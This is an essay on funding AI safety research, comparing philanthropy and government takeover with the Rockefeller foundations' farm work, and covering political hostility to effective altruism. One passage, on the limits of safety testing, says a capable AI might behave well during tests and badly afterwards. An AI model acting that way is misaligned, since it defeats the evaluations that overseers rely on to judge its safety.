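Safety research is much harder to judge by results than wheat research, whose effects any official could see in Mexico's harvest figures. If a new safeguard cut the yearly chance of a serious AI accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without an accident would rise from 82 to 90 per cent. After ten years without an accident, an official would have almost no evidence that the safeguard had worked, although it had halved the yearly risk.

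Road safety offers a way around this. As ABC News explains, American government researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and set standards. This way, they don't have to wait for real drivers to die. Researchers can test AI systems too, and Coefficient Giving has helped pay for tests such as Cybench, for hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, for biological risks.

These tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a model that fails to break into a computer might have succeeded with a better prompt. Deception is even harder to rule out, because a capable AI system, unlike a car, might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from September, reports that people were concerned about how hard it had become to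 monitor OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. It also traces that month's surge of public attention to Coxon's resignation and to company heads who called for a slowdown, not to a research result.

Donors can still follow the advice to produce something visible, but they will probably find it easier to show officials a problem than a solution. An official who has seen the problem may respond with a ban, a new law or a defence contract instead of research grants. Publication also matters. In August, members of Congress asked why the American testing centre had stopped releasing its reports.

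This difference only slightly weakens the case for training people, because somebody still has to run the tests and explain to a minister why ten years without an incident prove little.

### What governments want from AI

The foundations' crop research gave governments more of the grain they already wanted, but safety research may slow down something governments want. Scribner reports that the Trump administration argues the safety movement's outlook would let China get ahead in AI. Forlini (2026) adds in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that officials worry a slowdown could hurt the stock market.

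The American government spends far more on using AI than on testing it. If it spent more on "AI safety", the money could easily go mainly to research that helps the armed forces use AI reliably, much as the nanotechnology budget grew without supporting work on molecular assemblers.

The US government acts when it sees a threat to security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It lifted them by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The White House then set up a programme to coordinate fixes for computer security flaws, but the agencies it named did not include the testing centre. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes both decisions. These decisions suggest that Washington will pay for protection against hackers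 sooner than for research on whether an AI system shares its users' aims.

This is a strong reason for a donor who cares about alignment to keep funding the field. The advice to build a shared institution still applies to some countries. Canada and Australia have none of the largest AI companies and depend on systems built elsewhere, so they may value safety research more than the United States does. The advice to train experts also still applies, because a government's priorities can change faster than it can educate them. Forlini cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and a later administration may want to respond to that concern.

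### Models that outsiders cannot use

Weaver could buy a biologist an ultracentrifuge, but an AI safety donor who can buy computing time still can't buy access to a model that a company keeps private. This is a serious problem for Gilliam's advice, because a trusted officer with a large budget may still be unable to arrange the most important experiments. Gilliam's recommendation to pay for scientific instruments also works only when someone is willing to sell them.

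Researchers outside the AI companies can still do a lot. Percy Liang's group at Stanford University created Cybench, which others can run on models the group never sees. Redwood also did its early research on AI control outside the companies. Mathematicians can study debate or learning without access to the newest model. Training researchers also remains useful, provided some of them end up working where they have access to the models.

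An official institute has a better chance than a charity of getting access to companies' models, and several governments together might have a better chance than one. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new American centre. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and ABC News found no explanation of how the government would check on them. A shared institute would also depend on the companies' goodwill unless it had a legal right to inspect their models.

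### Suspicion of the donors

AI safety donors also have a political problem in Washington. Many are linked to effective altruism, a movement that asks people to use evidence and reason to do the most good with their money and time. In September 2026, after several company heads called for slower AI development, the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks called organisations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump said the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax.

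That month, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser accused the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at its foundation. Amodei denies being a member, but some of the ties are real. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a former head of a philanthropy that works on AI safety.

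*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a conservative student paper, makes a similar charge. It accuses linked donors, political committees and nonprofits of a planned campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. These groups may well coordinate, as advocacy groups usually do, but shared funding is weak evidence of a plot in a field where one donor provides so much of the money.

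Critics on the left distrust the same people for other reasons. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building the oligarchy they wanted.

Rockefeller faced similar objections when he asked Congress in 1910 to charter his foundation. The government was pursuing his oil company under antitrust law at the time, and EBSCO's reference article describes the dispute over "tainted money" that followed his request. The attorney general, George Wickersham, called the plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", according to NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy should be controversial*. The Rockefeller Foundation's own account says people feared that spending private money on public problems without public oversight might undermine democracy. Rockefeller gave up on Congress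 and obtained a charter from New York State in 1913.

The farm demonstrations drew a sharper attack. In May 1914 Senator William Kenyon introduced a bill to repeal the General Education Board's charter. A newspaper report from the day he introduced it, *Kenyon Introduces Repeal Measure*, says that the Board owned more than $2 million of stock in the Colorado company where a strike had brought in federal troops. Kenyon accused Rockefeller of using his wealth to influence politics. The law that created the federal farm service that year barred the Board from taking part.

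So the government continued the work but excluded the donor. Kenyon's attack was only part of the reason. Charles Louis Lang's dissertation on the law finds that many agricultural colleges already had such programmes, and that the new service guaranteed work its various backers wanted. Hostility to Rockefeller still helped bring about the handoff, because the critics objected to who was paying for the demonstrations, not to better farming.

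Although the insults are much the same, the hostility in 2026 is a more serious obstacle than the hostility to Rockefeller was, because the present administration objects to the idea behind the research as well as to the donors. A senator who disliked Rockefeller could solve the problem by voting public money for the demonstrations, but an official who thinks the danger from AI is a hoax has no reason to take over funding for research on it.

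The administration's dispute with Anthropic may already have affected who can work for the government. Collin Burns lost his post as head of the American testing centre within a week of his appointment in April. According to Сизов, The Washington Post's sources said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. That is bad news for donors who train people to staff public agencies, though the dispute may have concerned the company more than its safety views. Burns's successor resigned in July without a public explanation. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

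Suspicion of Rockefeller eventually became less of an obstacle. In 1925 the University of Wisconsin, where Weaver taught, accepted $12,500 from the General Education Board for medical research, and the state's labour federation protested. Time reported that the university's regents then voted 9 to 6 to refuse such gifts. They reversed the policy five years later. Suspicion returned in the 1950s, when Congressman Carroll Reece led an investigation of tax-exempt foundations, which he describes in his preface to Wormser's *Foundations*. Congress was increasing the NIH's budget in the same years, so it could distrust the Rockefeller Foundation and still pay for the kind of science the Foundation had supported.

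AI safety donors could pay a public agency to choose the grants, as Open Philanthropy did with the National Science Foundation. This would follow the early Rockefeller boards, which let universities choose the research, but the donors would lose the freedom for foundation officers that Gilliam values. Coefficient Giving prefers to bring in more donors, and it pointed out in 2025 that conservative groups benefit from openly conservative funders. New donors may help in Washington, but less so if they made their money from AI.

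### The case against seeking a handoff

A donor who accepts all these difficulties might conclude that governments should not take over the funding. Government money could redirect the research towards military uses or stop researchers from publishing awkward findings, and recent events at the American centre make both fears reasonable. Philanthropists can keep funding researchers whose work irritates officials. They also currently have enough money, so a poor public programme would not be better than none.

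Philanthropy, however, has its own biases and can end suddenly. A few dozen grantmakers now make many of the decisions, and a fall in technology shares could reduce their budgets. Voters have no say over the decisions or the budgets. A public programme would give the field another source of judgement about which research to support, even if it never became the main funder. Britain has shown that a government can fund alignment research without insisting on military uses.

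Others think AI companies should pay for safety research, on the principle that whoever creates a risk for profit should pay to reduce it. Philanthropy may even save the companies money. Suppose a company would spend $20 million on testing its models for hacking skills, but a foundation pays for the same tests first. The company can then spend its $20 million on faster chips, and the foundation has added very little safety.

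Company money would be more useful if the company did not choose the research. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets most of its money from fees they pay. A levy on AI companies could fund research in a similar way. A levy of 0.5 per cent on combined sales of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year, about three times what the British and American institutes would have together if their planned increases went through. But an industry body can become too friendly to its members, especially when they are few and very large.

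Regulation would also make companies pay for safety research, without government having to take over grants from philanthropy. Carmakers, for example, pay to meet safety standards, while the government sets the rules and tests cars. This is probably the best alternative to a handoff, because companies would have to pay regardless of a donor's fortune or their own goodwill. Research that no company needs for meeting a standard would still require another funder. The regulator would also need its own experts and reliable tests, both of which philanthropists already fund.
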